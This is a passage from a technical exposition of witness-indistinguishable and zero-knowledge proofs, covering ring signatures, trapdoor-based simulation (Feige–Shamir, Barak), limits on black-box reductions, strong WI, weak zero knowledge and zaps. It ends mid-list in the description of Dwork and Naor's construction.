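A signer can turn such a proof into a signature by replacing the verifier's total challenge with a hash of the message and the commitments. In the example with the keys 9 and 13, the signer prepares the commitments 18 and 9 and hashes them with the message. If the result is 8, the signer continues as before. The signature consists of the commitments, the two challenges and the two responses. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the equations. A forger with neither secret would need the hash to equal the sum of the two challenges it fixed in advance.

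The signature shows that the holder of one of the two keys signed the message, and it is perfectly WI as to which key was used. Cramer and colleagues proposed such signatures for employees who sign on behalf of a company rather than as individuals. Cryptographers now call the one-of-n version a ring signature. No one has to set up the group, so if two people already use Schnorr signatures, either can make a one-of-two signature with their existing keys. The signer needs the other person's public key but not their consent.

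In group signatures, which Chaum and Van Heyst introduced in 1991, an authority can later open a signature and identify the signer. Cramer and colleagues point out that their own signatures lack this feature. Its absence protects a whistleblower, but is a defect in applications where someone must be able to settle a dispute about who signed.

### A trapdoor for the simulator

In a ring signature, the alternative witness belongs to another person. In other protocols, it can be a trapdoor, which is information that the honest prover never has. To prove x, the prover proves the weaker statement "x is true, or I know a trapdoor". If a cheating prover cannot obtain the trapdoor and a simulator can, a WI proof of the weaker statement is a zero-knowledge proof or argument of x.

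Barak (2004), in *Non-Black-Box Techniques in Cryptography*, describes the general form, which he calls the FLS technique after Feige, Lapidot and Shamir. The protocol has two stages. The first only determines what counts as a trapdoor and does not involve x. In the second, the prover gives a WI proof that x is true or that the prover knows a trapdoor for the first stage. The honest prover uses its witness w for x.

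The simulator runs a simulated first stage that gives it a trapdoor, then follows the honest prover's instructions in the second stage with the trapdoor in place of w. To show that the verifier cannot detect the difference, one compares three views:

- a real first stage, followed by a proof that uses w
- a simulated first stage, followed by a proof that uses w
- a simulated first stage, followed by a proof that uses the trapdoor

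The first and second views are indistinguishable because the simulated first stage is indistinguishable from a real one. The second and third are indistinguishable because w and the trapdoor are both witnesses for the same statement and the proof is WI. The simulator could not produce the second view, but it does not need to, because that view is used only in this argument.

Even if x has only one witness, the weaker statement has a second one in the simulated run, which is sufficient for the argument.

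### Feige and Shamir's two-phase argument

In Feige and Shamir's constant-round zero-knowledge protocol, the verifier holds the trapdoor. The following version uses discrete logarithms.

1. The verifier sends two public keys, such as 9 and 13, and proves with the one-of-two protocol that it knows the logarithm of at least one.
2. The prover gives a WI proof of knowledge that it has a witness for x or the logarithm of 9 or 13.

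Suppose an efficient prover convinces the verifier of a false x. The knowledge extractor for the second phase then produces a witness, which must be one of the logarithms because x is false. But the first phase is WH, so the prover could not have computed either logarithm. A prover with unlimited time could compute them, so the protocol is an argument and not a proof.

The simulator can rewind the verifier to get two answers in the first phase, compute a logarithm from them, and use it as the trapdoor in the second phase.

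The verifier's own proof in the first phase only needs to be WH, because the prover must not learn the trapdoor but may learn anything else. The zero-knowledge property of the full protocol limits what the verifier learns from the prover, so it places no limit on what the prover learns from the verifier's proof. If that proof also had to be zero knowledge, the construction would be circular, since it would need a constant-round zero-knowledge protocol in order to build one.

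Feige and Shamir put the trapdoor into the commitments instead of the statement. The numbers from Okamoto's scheme show how this can work. To commit to a bit m, the prover picks a random r and sends 2^r × 3^m. With r = 2 and m = 0, it sends 4. Someone who knows that 3 = 2^8 can also open 4 as a commitment to 1, with r = 5, because 2^5 × 3 = 27. Without this logarithm, the prover cannot open a commitment in two ways. (To give the verifier the second witness it needs for WH, the scheme can use two such numbers and split each bit into two parts, so that either logarithm is enough to change the bit.)

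With such commitments, the simulator can run all 40 copies of Blum's protocol in parallel because it no longer has to guess 40 bits. It sends arbitrary commitments, waits for the verifier's requests, and opens the commitments to whatever values the requests require.

The number of messages depends on the assumption. Feige and Shamir obtain zero-knowledge arguments for all of NP in five messages if one-way functions exist, and in four if one-to-one one-way functions exist. If discrete logarithms are hard, four messages give perfect zero knowledge. Four is the minimum for black-box simulation. Goldreich and Kahan's five-message proof needs the stronger assumption that claw-free functions exist. Lindell (2012) credits Feige and Shamir with the first constant-round zero-knowledge arguments of knowledge. The corresponding result for proofs was folklore, and Lindell wrote *A Note on Constant-Round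 Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Knowledge* because he knew of no published proof of it.

### A shared random string

If everyone has access to the same random string, the prover can write its proof as a single message. Feige and Shamir mention the RAND Corporation's published tables of random numbers as a possible source. Such a non-interactive proof is zero knowledge if a simulator can produce a string and a proof that together look like a real string and proof. In the early schemes, this guarantee failed when more than about log n provers used the same string.

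Feige, Lapidot and Shamir (1999), in *Multiple noninteractive zero knowledge proofs under general assumptions*, showed how polynomially many provers can each give polynomially many proofs from one shared string. The trapdoor is a seed for a pseudorandom generator, an efficient program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. Part of the shared string serves as a target, and the prover shows that the statement x is true or that some seed produces the target.

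With seeds of 100 bits and a target of 200 bits, at most 2^100 of the 2^200 possible targets are outputs of the generator. A random target is one of them with probability at most 2^−100, and if it is not, the second half of the statement is false. The simulator picks a seed, puts the generator's output on that seed into the shared string, and uses the seed as its witness in every proof.

For this to work, the underlying proofs must remain WI when many provers share the string. Feige and Shamir show that they do, by changing the witness in one proof at a time as in the composition theorem. They also show that a single non-interactive zero-knowledge proof with an efficient prover is WI. This is less obvious than it is for interactive proofs, because a judge might output 1 more often for proofs using w₁ on half of the possible strings, and more often for proofs using w₂ on the other half. Such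 a judge could tell the witnesses apart on any given string, but its advantage averaged over all strings would be zero, so it would not directly contradict zero knowledge.

Feige and Shamir build a second judge that is given both witnesses. It generates many sample proofs with each witness on the same string, uses them to find which way the first judge's output is biased on that string, and reverses that output where necessary. The corrected judge has an advantage on average, which contradicts zero knowledge. The argument requires an efficient prover because the second judge must run the honest prover to produce the samples. Feige and Shamir note that one earlier protocol, whose prover had exponential time and made no random choices of its own, could not be WI.

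They use these proofs to build a signature scheme that also relies on an alternative witness. Each user has two secret keys, i and j, for a pseudorandom function, which is a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The public key consists of commitments to i and j. To sign a message m, the user publishes the function's values on m under both keys, with a WI proof that at least one of the values is correct.

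A forged signature must contain at least one correct value, say the one under i. Someone who wants to predict this function without knowing i can choose j, ask for the function's value under i on each message the forger wants signed, and use j as the witness in the proofs. The forger cannot tell that the proofs never used i as the witness, so it still produces a forgery, which contains the value under i on a new message. If the function is pseudorandom and the commitments are secure, no efficient algorithm can predict that value. Unlike some versions of the Bellare and Goldwasser scheme on which it builds, this scheme does not require signers to keep a record of earlier signatures.

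### The verifier's program as the trapdoor

Feige and Shamir's simulator obtains its trapdoor by rewinding the verifier. Barak's simulator uses the verifier's program as its trapdoor. It has this program from the start, so it doesn't rewind the verifier.

In the first stage of his simplest version, the verifier sends a single message, a random string of 6n bits. The prover then shows that x is true or that some program of fewer than 3n bits prints this string within a certain time. There are 2^(6n) possible strings but fewer than 2^(3n) such programs, so a random string has a short program with probability below 2^(−3n). The second claim is therefore almost certainly false when the verifier is honest.

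Suppose a dishonest verifier's program, including x, takes up at most 2n bits. The simulator replaces the verifier's coin tosses with the output of a pseudorandom generator on a short seed. The verifier's message is then the output of a program of fewer than 3n bits, made up of the verifier, the generator and the seed. The simulator has this program and uses it as the witness.

This version does not cover verifiers with a long auxiliary input, which have no short program. Barak therefore adds a commitment.

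1. The prover commits to a string of zeros.
2. The verifier sends a random string r.
3. The prover gives a WI argument that x is true or that the string under the commitment is a program that outputs r when given the commitment as input.

A cheating prover has to commit to a program before it sees r. A program gives only one output for a given input, so a random n-bit r matches that output with probability at most 2^−n. The simulator commits to the verifier's own program, so the r that the verifier sends in reply is the program's output on the commitment.

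To allow programs of any length, the full protocol commits to a short hash of the program. Many programs share a hash, so a program that outputs r may exist even when the verifier is honest. The protocol therefore relies on the prover being unable to find one, so the second stage has to be an argument of knowledge. That stage must also be a universal argument, because no fixed polynomial bounds the running time of every efficient verifier.

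If there are hash functions for which no efficient algorithm can find two inputs with the same output, Barak's protocol is a zero-knowledge argument for all of NP with a constant number of messages, in which the verifier sends only random bits. Goldreich and Krawczyk had proved that no black-box simulator can exist for such a protocol unless the problem is easy. Barak's protocol also remains zero knowledge in n simultaneous runs, where n is the security parameter, and its simulator always runs within a fixed polynomial time limit, not just on average. Black-box simulators cannot achieve either of these properties in a constant number of messages. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues about constant-round proofs does not rule out Barak's protocol, because it is only an argument.

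The trapdoor makes the protocol unsound under the Fiat–Shamir method, which replaces the verifier with a public hash function. A cheating prover then knows in advance how r will be computed, so it can commit to a program that does the same computation, obtain the trapdoor, and prove any false statement. This happens with every hash function, even though the interactive protocol is sound.

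## Statements with one witness, and leaks of partial information

The protocols with a built-in alternative witness all prove a weaker statement than the original. If a prover must prove the original statement and that statement has only one witness, witness indistinguishability (WI) guarantees nothing. WI also does not protect information that all the witnesses share. For example, a proof that a commitment is well formed could reveal the committed bit and still be WI.

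Forty copies of Blum's protocol can be run in parallel on a large graph with a single Hamiltonian cycle. Nobody knows how a verifier could compute the cycle from the three messages, but no general proof rules it out. Haitner and colleagues explain why the usual kind of security proof cannot show that the cycle stays hidden.

### Turning the knowledge extractor on the reduction

The usual proof is a black-box reduction, which uses an attacker only by running it and reading its outputs. Here the attacker is a cheating verifier V′ that finds witnesses after interacting with the prover. The reduction R receives a statement x and must use V′ either to find a witness for x or to break the assumption behind the protocol, such as the hiding property of the commitments. If no efficient algorithm can do either, no efficient V′ exists.

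A black-box reduction R must work with every successful V′, even one with unlimited time. Suppose V′ sends random challenge bits, checks the answers and, if all are correct, finds the witness by exhaustive search and outputs it. An efficient algorithm M can then run R without V′.

1. When R expects a challenge, M sends random bits, as V′ would.
2. If R answers incorrectly, M ends the conversation, as V′ would.
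3. If R answers correctly, it has acted as a successful prover. M rewinds R, sends a different challenge and computes the witness from the two sets of answers, as a knowledge extractor does. It then gives this witness to R as the output of V′.

R receives the same messages as it would from V′, so it still succeeds. If the commitments are secure, R must output a witness for x, so M has found one from x alone. The reduction can therefore exist only if witnesses are easy to find.

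Step 3 works because the statement has only one witness, so M and V′ must return the same string. The argument does not apply to Feige and Shamir's reduction for pairs of statements. That reduction plays the prover with a witness w′ that it generated itself, and it succeeds because V′ returns a witness for the other statement about half the time. M could extract only w′ from this reduction, so it could not replace V′.

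### Which reductions the theorems exclude

Haitner and colleagues prove three theorems about constant-round proofs with negligible soundness error in which the verifier sends only random bits. Each statement has exactly one witness and comes from a distribution on which no efficient algorithm finds witnesses.

Some reductions, such as black-box zero-knowledge simulators, are oblivious, meaning that one procedure works for every distribution of statements. An oblivious reduction can exist only if an efficient randomised algorithm can tell true statements from false ones. This follows easily from Goldreich and Krawczyk's result about black-box simulators.

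Other reductions are tailored to a particular distribution. Feige and Shamir's, for example, draws its own companion statements from the generator and runs V′ on those too. Goldreich and Krawczyk did not need to consider this possibility because it does not help a zero-knowledge simulator. Haitner and colleagues rule out tailored reductions for every proof of knowledge, as long as the reduction finishes running V′ on one statement before it starts on another. As far as they knew, every reduction in the literature did so. The theorem applies to parallel repetition of Blum's protocol and of the three-colouring protocol, with any commitment scheme.

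A reduction might switch between statements, so rewinding it in one conversation could disturb others still in progress. Haitner and colleagues rule out such reductions only if they must work with every possible commitment scheme. These reductions must then work even with a scheme that M makes up as it goes along, recording the contents of each commitment. M can read the witness from the commitments in an accepted conversation without rewinding. In Blum's protocol, a prover that has committed to no relabelled copy of the graph passes 40 repetitions with probability at most 2^-40, so M almost always finds the witness. The theorems don't rule out reductions that switch between statements and depend on a specific commitment scheme.

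None of this lets a verifier find the cycle, because M extracts a witness from a reduction by rewinding it, and a real verifier cannot rewind the prover. The theorems also do not cover proofs that examine the attacker's program, as Barak's simulator does. Haitner and colleagues point out that we cannot realistically hope to rule these out unconditionally. Barak, Lindell and Vadhan had shown that the parallel Hamiltonicity protocol is zero knowledge if small circuits can solve circuit satisfiability. Few researchers believe that such circuits exist, but nobody has proved that they do not.

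### Schnorr's scheme and standard assumptions

The same question arises for Schnorr's identification scheme, which was designed for practical use, because each public key has only one secret key. In *Limits of provable security from standard assumptions* (2011), Pass proved that no black-box reduction can base the scheme's security on a standard assumption. The result applies to all constant-round protocols with special soundness and one witness per statement, when they must remain witness hiding (WH) over many sequential runs.

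Chung, Lin and colleagues (2013) give the exact statement in *On the Power of Nonuniformity in Proofs of Security*. An assumption is a game between a challenger and an attacker, such as inverting a one-way function or telling a pseudorandom string from a random one. It is a bounded-round assumption if some fixed polynomial limits the number of rounds. The result applies even to a very weak form of WH, which an attacker breaks only if, for every true statement, it always finds the witness after hearing a certain polynomial number of proofs. If, for every such number of proofs, a black-box reduction derives this guarantee from a bounded-round assumption, then an efficient algorithm breaks the assumption.

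The proof again replaces the attacker with an extractor that rewinds the reduction. But the reduction also exchanges messages with the challenger, which the extractor cannot rewind, so the theorem considers many sequential proofs. If the game has ten messages and the attacker receives 100 proofs, at least 90 pass without any message to or from the challenger. The extractor can safely rewind the reduction during one of these. The full proof must also deal with reductions that rewind the attacker.

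Pass's theorem originally covered only uniform reductions, which are single programs for all attackers and input lengths. Chung and colleagues extended it to nonuniform reductions, which may contain advice that depends on the attacker. They discuss a commitment scheme where such advice helps. The receiver sends a string s, and the committer then proves that its commitment is valid or that it knows the input that a one-way permutation maps to s. A deterministic attacker always sends the same s, so a nonuniform reduction can have the matching input built in and use it as an alternative witness. They show that no uniform black-box reduction can prove this scheme secure from a bounded-round assumption with an efficient challenger, unless the assumption is false.

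Stronger assumptions can still help. In a "one-more" discrete logarithm game, an attacker may ask an oracle for as many discrete logarithms as it likes, but to win it must produce at least one more than it asked for. The attacker chooses the number of questions, so this is not a bounded-round game. Pass's paper also shows that black-box reductions cannot base the one-more assumption on standard assumptions.

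The small numbers from the previous section illustrate how this assumption protects Schnorr's scheme. Suppose an impersonator plays the prover without knowing the secret for the key 9. They send 16 as the commitment without knowing its logarithm to base 2. When the verifier sends the challenge 3, they ask the oracle for the logarithm of 16 × 9^3 = 3 modulo 23, and send the answer, 8, as the response. If a cheating verifier then computes the secret, 5, the impersonator can use it to work out the logarithm of 16 as 8 − 3 × 5 = −7, or 4 modulo 11. The impersonator now has two logarithms after asking for only one. With k runs they would have k + 1 after asking for k, so they could use a verifier that finds the secret to break the assumption.

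Deng, Song and colleagues (2017) prove in *On Instance Compression, Schnorr/Guillou-Quisquater, and the Security of Classic Protocols* that a single run of Schnorr's scheme is witness hiding under a weaker assumption of this type.

### How WI can protect an only witness

In a later version of the paper, *On the Security of Classic Protocols for Unique Witness Relations*, Deng and colleagues give a more general positive result. Every WI protocol, including Blum's protocol and the three-colouring protocol, is also WH if the distribution of single-witness statements meets certain conditions.

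A verifier may be unable to tell a statement with one witness from a statement with many. A variant of Okamoto's scheme shows how this helps. In Okamoto's scheme with generators 2 and 3, the key 4 has eleven witnesses, including (3, 4) and (2, 0). The variant adds a second pair of generators and a second key, and requires the same two exponents to fit both keys.

- If the second generators are 4 and 9, the secret (3, 4) gives the second key 4^3 × 9^4 = 16. Since 4 = 2^2 and 9 = 3^2, the second key is always the square of the first, and all eleven witnesses fit both keys.
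- If the second generators are 4 and 6, the secret (3, 4) gives the second key 4^3 × 6^4 = 6. None of the other ten witnesses fits this key, so (3, 4) is the only witness.

Two pairs of generators are matched if raising both members of the first pair to the same power gives the second pair, as squaring 2 and 3 gives 4 and 9. Under the decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption, no efficient test can distinguish matched from unmatched generators in a large group.

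Suppose a verifier often finds the only witness when the generators are unmatched. It must succeed almost as often when they are matched, because otherwise someone could break DDH by choosing a secret, playing the prover and checking whether the verifier succeeds. With matched generators there are many witnesses, so the argument for Okamoto's scheme applies, and the verifier's answers would reveal the logarithm of 3 to base 2. If DDH holds, no efficient algorithm can compute this logarithm, so no such verifier exists.

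This argument does not conflict with the negative results. Haitner and colleagues count a reduction as successful if it finds a witness or inverts a one-way function, but the reduction here may instead succeed by distinguishing two kinds of generators. Pass's theorem applies only when every statement in the relation has a single witness, and this relation includes statements with matched generators, which have more than one.

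### Individual bits of a witness

A verifier that cannot compute a whole witness might still learn part of one. Feige and Shamir ended their paper by asking whether the conditions that make WI protocols WH also make them hide partial information, such as individual bits of the witness.

For pairs of independently drawn statements, WI proofs also hide partial information about the witness. Suppose the prover shows that it has a witness for x₁ or x₂, and a verifier guesses the first bit of w₁ correctly 60% of the time when the prover uses w₁. The verifier must also be right about 60% of the time when the prover uses w₂, because WI holds even against a judge that knows w₁ and can check the guess. Anyone who has only x₁ could reproduce this second case by generating x₂ with w₂ and playing the prover, so the bit was already predictable from x₁ with about 60% accuracy, and the proof did not make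 it easier to guess. The same argument works for any other yes-or-no question about w₁.

Witness indistinguishability (WI) does not guarantee that a protocol hides information contained in every witness. All the Hamiltonian cycles of a large graph might share an edge that nobody can identify efficiently. A protocol that revealed this edge would reveal the same edge whichever cycle the prover used, so it could still be WI. Haitner and colleagues prove their theorems for any efficiently computable function that has the same value for every witness. When a statement has only one witness, this includes the function that outputs the whole witness.

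### Strong witness indistinguishability

Commitments are the most important example of this problem. Suppose a prover commits to a bit b under the public key 9 by choosing a random r and sending the pair (2^r, 9^r × 2^b) modulo 23. With r = 4, the commitment to 0 is (16, 6) and the commitment to 1 is (16, 12). In a large group, no efficient receiver can tell which bit such a pair contains without the secret key.

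The prover now wants to show that (16, 6) is a valid commitment without revealing the bit. The only witness is the opening b = 0, r = 4. A protocol in which the prover announces b and then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the commitment contains b is WI, even though it reveals the bit. WI only requires that the verifier cannot tell which of two witnesses for the same commitment the prover used. A commitment to 0 and a commitment to 1 are different statements, so WI does not prevent the verifier from distinguishing them.

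Goldreich's strong witness indistinguishability (strong WI) covers this case. Brakerski and Kalai, in *Witness Indistinguishability for any Single-Round Argument with Applications to Access Control*, define it using two distributions, each of which produces a statement and a witness. If no efficient test can distinguish the statements alone, strong WI requires that no efficient verifier can distinguish the statements together with their proofs. In the example, one distribution produces random commitments to 0 with their openings, and the other does the same for 1. The protocol that announces b is not strong WI. Ordinary WI is the special case in which both distributions produce the same fixed statement but may give the prover different witnesses.

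Every zero-knowledge protocol is strong WI. A real proof about a commitment to either bit is indistinguishable from the simulator's output on that commitment. The simulator is efficient, so its outputs on commitments to 0 and to 1 must also be indistinguishable, or it could be used to tell the commitments apart. Real proofs about the two commitments are therefore indistinguishable too. For ordinary WI, Rosen's equivalent definition allows a simulator with unlimited time. Such a simulator would not be enough for strong WI, because it could recover the committed bit and include it in its output.

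Strong WI is useful when a prover must prove something about a hidden value. Brakerski and Kalai want to turn any two-message argument into a WI one. Their prover commits to its original answer instead of sending it, then proves that the verifier would have accepted the committed answer. They use a strong WI protocol for this proof because the commitment can contain only one answer, so ordinary WI would not guarantee any privacy. One application is access control, where a user who holds secret keys for certain attributes can give a short proof that the attributes satisfy an access rule, without revealing which qualifying set of attributes they hold.

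### Strong WI in parallel runs

Unlike ordinary WI, strong WI can fail when two copies run in parallel. For example, one can adapt Feige and Shamir's wrapped protocol for discrete logarithms to prove knowledge of a commitment's opening. A single run is zero knowledge and therefore strong WI, but with two copies, the verifier can use the same forwarding attack to learn the opening, which includes the committed bit.

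The hybrid argument for ordinary WI fails when all the runs are about the same commitment, because the attacker would need the opening to play the other provers, and the opening contains the bit it is trying to learn. The argument still works if each run is about its own independently generated commitment, because the attacker can generate the other commitments itself and so knows their openings.

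Running a zero-knowledge protocol many times in parallel therefore gives an ordinary WI proof, but not necessarily a strong WI one. Haitner and colleagues deduce from their theorems that, for some pairs of indistinguishable distributions, certain black-box methods cannot show that parallel repetition of Blum's protocol or the three-colouring protocol is strong WI.

### Simulators for a single judge

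Full zero knowledge would solve both problems, but it is difficult to achieve in few messages. Khurana, Malavolta and Tomer, in *Weak Zero-Knowledge via the Goldreich-Levin Theorem*, aim for a weaker guarantee that still implies WH and strong WI. The two guarantees differ in the order in which one chooses the simulator and the judge, also called the distinguisher.

- In zero knowledge, for every verifier there is a simulator that fools every efficient judge.
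- In weak zero knowledge, for every verifier and every efficient judge there is a simulator that fools that judge.

A weak simulator may thus depend on the judge, and may even run the judge as part of its own computation. This is called distinguisher-dependent simulation.

The weaker definition is enough for WH because a single judge can test whether the verifier has found a witness. If the verifier succeeds in 10% of real runs, the simulator for this judge must produce views that lead to a witness almost as often. The simulator has no witness, so one was already easy to find. The same reasoning applies to any yes-or-no question about the witness. For strong WI, the argument used for full zero knowledge also works with the simulator for the judge that supposedly tells the two kinds of proof apart.

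The name "weak zero knowledge" can be confusing, because *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (2026) uses it for a different relaxation, in which the errors in completeness, soundness and zero knowledge may be as large as constants.

Full zero knowledge with black-box simulation needs four messages if the soundness error is negligible. Khurana and colleagues note that two messages are not enough for full zero knowledge at all, except for problems that efficient randomised algorithms can already solve. Weak zero knowledge is possible in three messages, and strong WI is possible in two if the verifier sends its message before it learns the statement.

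### Learning the verifier's challenge from the judge

Jain, Kalai, Khurana and Rothblum used this kind of simulation in 2017 with oblivious transfer, in which a sender has two messages and a receiver chooses one to receive without the sender learning which. In the version they need, the other message stays hidden even from a receiver with unlimited time.

In one copy of a protocol like Blum's, the verifier's challenge is a bit b. The prover offers its answers to b = 0 and b = 1 as the two messages in an oblivious transfer. The verifier uses b to choose one and receives only that answer, and the prover does not see b.

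A simulator could prepare an answer to either challenge, but it does not know which one the verifier chose. It can find out by experimenting with the distinguisher, the algorithm that tries to tell simulated proofs from real ones.

1. It draws other statements from the same distribution, together with their witnesses, so that it can give honest proofs of these.
2. In some of these proofs it replaces the answer to b = 0 with garbage, and in others it replaces the answer to b = 1. It runs the judge on each and records how often the judge outputs 1.
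3. If neither change affects the judge, garbage is enough to fool it. If one change does, the verifier must have chosen that answer.
4. The simulator returns to the original statement and prepares commitments that fit the challenge it has found.

Suppose the judge outputs 1 for 80% of honest proofs. If replacing the answer to b = 0 with garbage leaves this rate at 80%, but replacing the answer to b = 1 with garbage lowers it to 55%, the verifier's bit is 1. A few hundred trials are enough to detect such a difference. Smaller differences take more trials, but the number stays polynomial as long as the judge's advantage is not negligible. With 40 copies, the simulator can look for the challenges one copy at a time instead of guessing them all at once.

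This method needs the verifier to send its challenge before anyone chooses the statement, which Khurana and colleagues call the non-adaptive setting. If the verifier already knew the statement, it could make the bit b depend on it, and experiments with other statements would then reveal nothing about the bit used for this one. The method must also be able to draw other statements with witnesses, so the guarantee holds for a distribution of statements, not for each individual statement.

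In 2019, Bitansky, Khurana and Paneth removed the non-adaptive restriction under standard assumptions, including fully homomorphic encryption, which allows arbitrary computation on encrypted data. Their simulator also relies on encryption that is random self-reducible, so anyone can turn a particular ciphertext into a random one with the same content. The commitments above have this property. Multiplying (16, 6) by a fresh commitment to 0, such as (8, 16), gives (13, 4), which also contains 0. A judge that can usually tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 can therefore help to decrypt any particular ciphertext. The simulator uses such a judge to decrypt a ciphertext and obtain a trapdoor. If the judge cannot tell the encryptions apart, the simulator does not need the trapdoor.

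### Recovering a trapdoor one bit at a time

Khurana and colleagues asked whether distinguisher-dependent simulation requires encryption with such special structure. Their three-message protocol uses trapdoor functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret trapdoor.

1. The prover commits to a random string r₀.
2. The verifier sends a random string r₁ and the public key of a trapdoor function f, and keeps the trapdoor.
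3. The prover opens nothing, but sends an encryption of the bit 0 that the verifier can read with its trapdoor. It also gives a WI proof that x is true, or that the ciphertext contains 1, or that it knows the input that f maps to y, where r₀ and r₁ together determine y.

The verifier accepts if the WI proof is valid and the ciphertext contains 0. A cheating prover cannot use the second alternative, because the verifier would decrypt the ciphertext and reject. It cannot use the third either, because it does not control y, and f is hard to invert even for someone who knows the random string that produced y.

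To encrypt a bit, the prover picks random strings a and s and sends f(a), s and the bit masked by the inner product of a and s. The inner product is 1 if the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise. For a = 1011 and s = 0110, the third position is the only one where both strings have a 1, so the inner product is 1. The verifier uses its trapdoor to recover a from f(a) and remove the mask.

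The simulator first tries encrypting 1, which makes the second alternative true and gives the simulator a witness for the WI proof. If the judge does not detect the change, the simulation is complete. If it does, it can predict the masking bit better than chance, so the simulator puts y in place of f(a), runs the judge with many different strings s, and collects its predictions of the inner product of s with the unknown preimage of y.

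If the predictions were always correct, four questions would be enough to recover a four-bit input, since s = 1000 gives the first bit, s = 0100 the second and so on. Goldreich and Levin showed how to recover the input even if the predictions are only slightly better than chance on random strings, correct with probability 1/2 + ε, in time polynomial in 1/ε and the length of the input. The simulator can then encrypt 0, as an honest prover does, and use the recovered input as its witness.

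A dishonest verifier could send a malformed key for which y has no matching input. To prevent this, the verifier sends two keys and gives a WI argument that at least one is well formed. As in the other protocols with trapdoors, WI makes the final switch of witness safe.

Like the protocol of Jain and colleagues, this one works only in the non-adaptive setting, because the simulator must sample other statements along with their witnesses when it queries the judge. The known protocols compare as follows.

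| Protocol | Messages | Guarantee | May the verifier see the statement first? | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 2 | Strong WI | No | Oblivious transfer secure against quasi-polynomial-time attackers |
| Jain and colleagues | 3 | Weak zero knowledge | No | Oblivious transfer with statistical secrecy for the sender |
| Bitansky, Khurana and Paneth | 3 | Weak zero knowledge | Yes | Fully homomorphic encryption and other standard assumptions |
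| Khurana and colleagues | 3 | Weak zero knowledge | No | Doubly enhanced injective trapdoor functions |

Quasi-polynomial time, such as n^(log n), grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Brakerski and Kalai note that oblivious transfer with this level of security exists if any of several standard problems, including DDH and learning with errors, is hard for quasi-polynomial-time attackers. The trapdoor functions in the last row must satisfy extra conditions on sampling their outputs, which natural versions of the RSA and Rabin functions meet.

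Khurana and colleagues leave open whether any public-key encryption scheme is enough for distinguisher-dependent simulation. They conjecture that two-message proofs with this kind of simulation require public-key cryptography.

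## Witness indistinguishable proofs in two messages and in one

Running Blum's protocol in parallel gives a three-message witness-indistinguishable (WI) proof for every problem in NP. Two messages are enough if suitable trapdoor permutations exist, and one is enough under further assumptions. Zero knowledge is impossible with one or two messages, except for problems that an efficient algorithm can solve.

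### Why two messages are too few for zero knowledge

In a two-message proof, the verifier asks a question and the prover answers it. For example, a prover with unlimited time can show that two graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, relabels it at random and asks which graph the result came from. If the graphs are different, the prover can always answer correctly, and otherwise it can only guess. An honest verifier already knows the answer, so it learns nothing, but a dishonest one could send a graph it found elsewhere and learn which of the two it matches.

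Zero knowledge requires a simulator even for dishonest verifiers. In *Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, Goldreich and Oren (1994) use such a simulator to test whether a statement x is true.

1. Choose random bits r and compute the question that the honest verifier would ask with them.
2. Run the simulator for a verifier that receives a question as its auxiliary input and passes it on. Give this simulator the question but not r.
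3. Take the prover's answer from the simulated conversation and check whether the honest verifier, using r, would accept it.

If x is true, the real prover's answer would pass, so the simulated answer almost always passes too, because otherwise a judge given r could tell the two apart. If x is false, the simulator is in the position of a cheating prover that is given the question but not r, so its answer almost always fails. The test is efficient because the simulator is. Any problem with a two-message zero-knowledge proof or argument therefore has an efficient randomised algorithm. For one-message proofs, the test runs the honest verifier's simulator and checks the resulting message with new random bits.

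The test does not extend to three messages, because the prover then goes first and the verifier's question may depend on what the prover sent. The test would have to run the simulator once to get the first message and again to get the answer, but the second run would usually start with a different first message. This difficulty disappears if the prover makes no random choices. Goldreich and Oren show that such a prover cannot give zero-knowledge proofs for hard problems in any number of messages.

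Their two-message theorem requires zero knowledge to hold for verifiers with auxiliary input. In *Lower Bounds for Non-Black-Box Zero Knowledge*, Barak, Lindell and Vadhan (2005) remove this requirement, under reasonable complexity assumptions, for proofs of NP-complete problems in which the verifier always accepts true statements. Lou, Manohar and Sahai note in *Witness Semantic Security* that even weak zero knowledge is impossible for two-message proofs that third parties must also be able to check.

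None of this affects WI, because a simulator for a WI proof may take unlimited time. The test above could then be as slow as an exhaustive search for a witness, so its existence would not lead to a contradiction. According to *Statistical ZAPR Arguments from Bilinear Maps* (2020), there are no lower bounds on the number of messages in a WI proof.

### Proofs under a shared random string

The two-message construction starts from non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs, in which the prover and verifier share a random string that neither controls. Katz, Aravamudhan and Wang (2004) explain these proofs in *Lecture 11* using hidden bits. These are like random bits written on the faces of a row of cards that only the prover can see. The prover may turn over any of the cards but cannot change them.

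A trapdoor permutation f can replace the cards. It rearranges the strings of k bits, and only someone with the trapdoor can efficiently reverse it. The parties cut the shared string into blocks of k bits. The prover generates f with its trapdoor and finds, for each block, the string z that f maps to it. The block's hidden bit is easy to compute from z, but no efficient algorithm can predict it from the block without the trapdoor. To reveal the bit, the prover sends z, and the verifier checks that f maps z to the block.

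The hidden bits replace the locked boxes in Blum's protocol. In Feige, Lapidot and Shamir's construction, a group of hidden bits sometimes forms the adjacency matrix of a random cycle through n vertices. The prover then relabels its graph G so that its own Hamiltonian cycle lies exactly on the hidden one, and reveals every entry of the matrix where G has no edge. These entries are all 0, so the verifier sees only 0s and a random relabelling. If G has no Hamiltonian cycle, the hidden cycle contains an edge that G lacks under any relabelling, so the prover would have to reveal a 1. When the hidden bits do not form a cycle, the prover reveals them all and moves on to the next group.

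A cheating prover could look at the shared string and then search for a permutation f that gives it hidden bits that let it cheat. Katz, Aravamudhan and Wang show by counting that this is unlikely to work. There are at most 2^k permutations to choose from, so if the chance of cheating with any particular one is at most 2^-2k, the chance that any of them works is at most 2^-k. With k = 100, the bound is 2^100 × 2^-200 = 2^-100. The verifier must also be able to check that f is a permutation.

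### Shifting many strings at once

Without a trusted source of randomness, the parties have to choose the string themselves. If the verifier chose the string, it might pick one of the rare ones under which a proof reveals the witness. If the prover chose the string, it could run the zero-knowledge simulator to get a string and a convincing proof of a false statement. Combining a string from each party does not help, because the prover goes second and can choose its string to make the combination whatever it likes.

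Dwork and Naor, in *Zaps and Their Applications*, solve this problem by having the verifier send many strings and the prover only one.

1. The verifier sends m random strings B₁, …, B_m.
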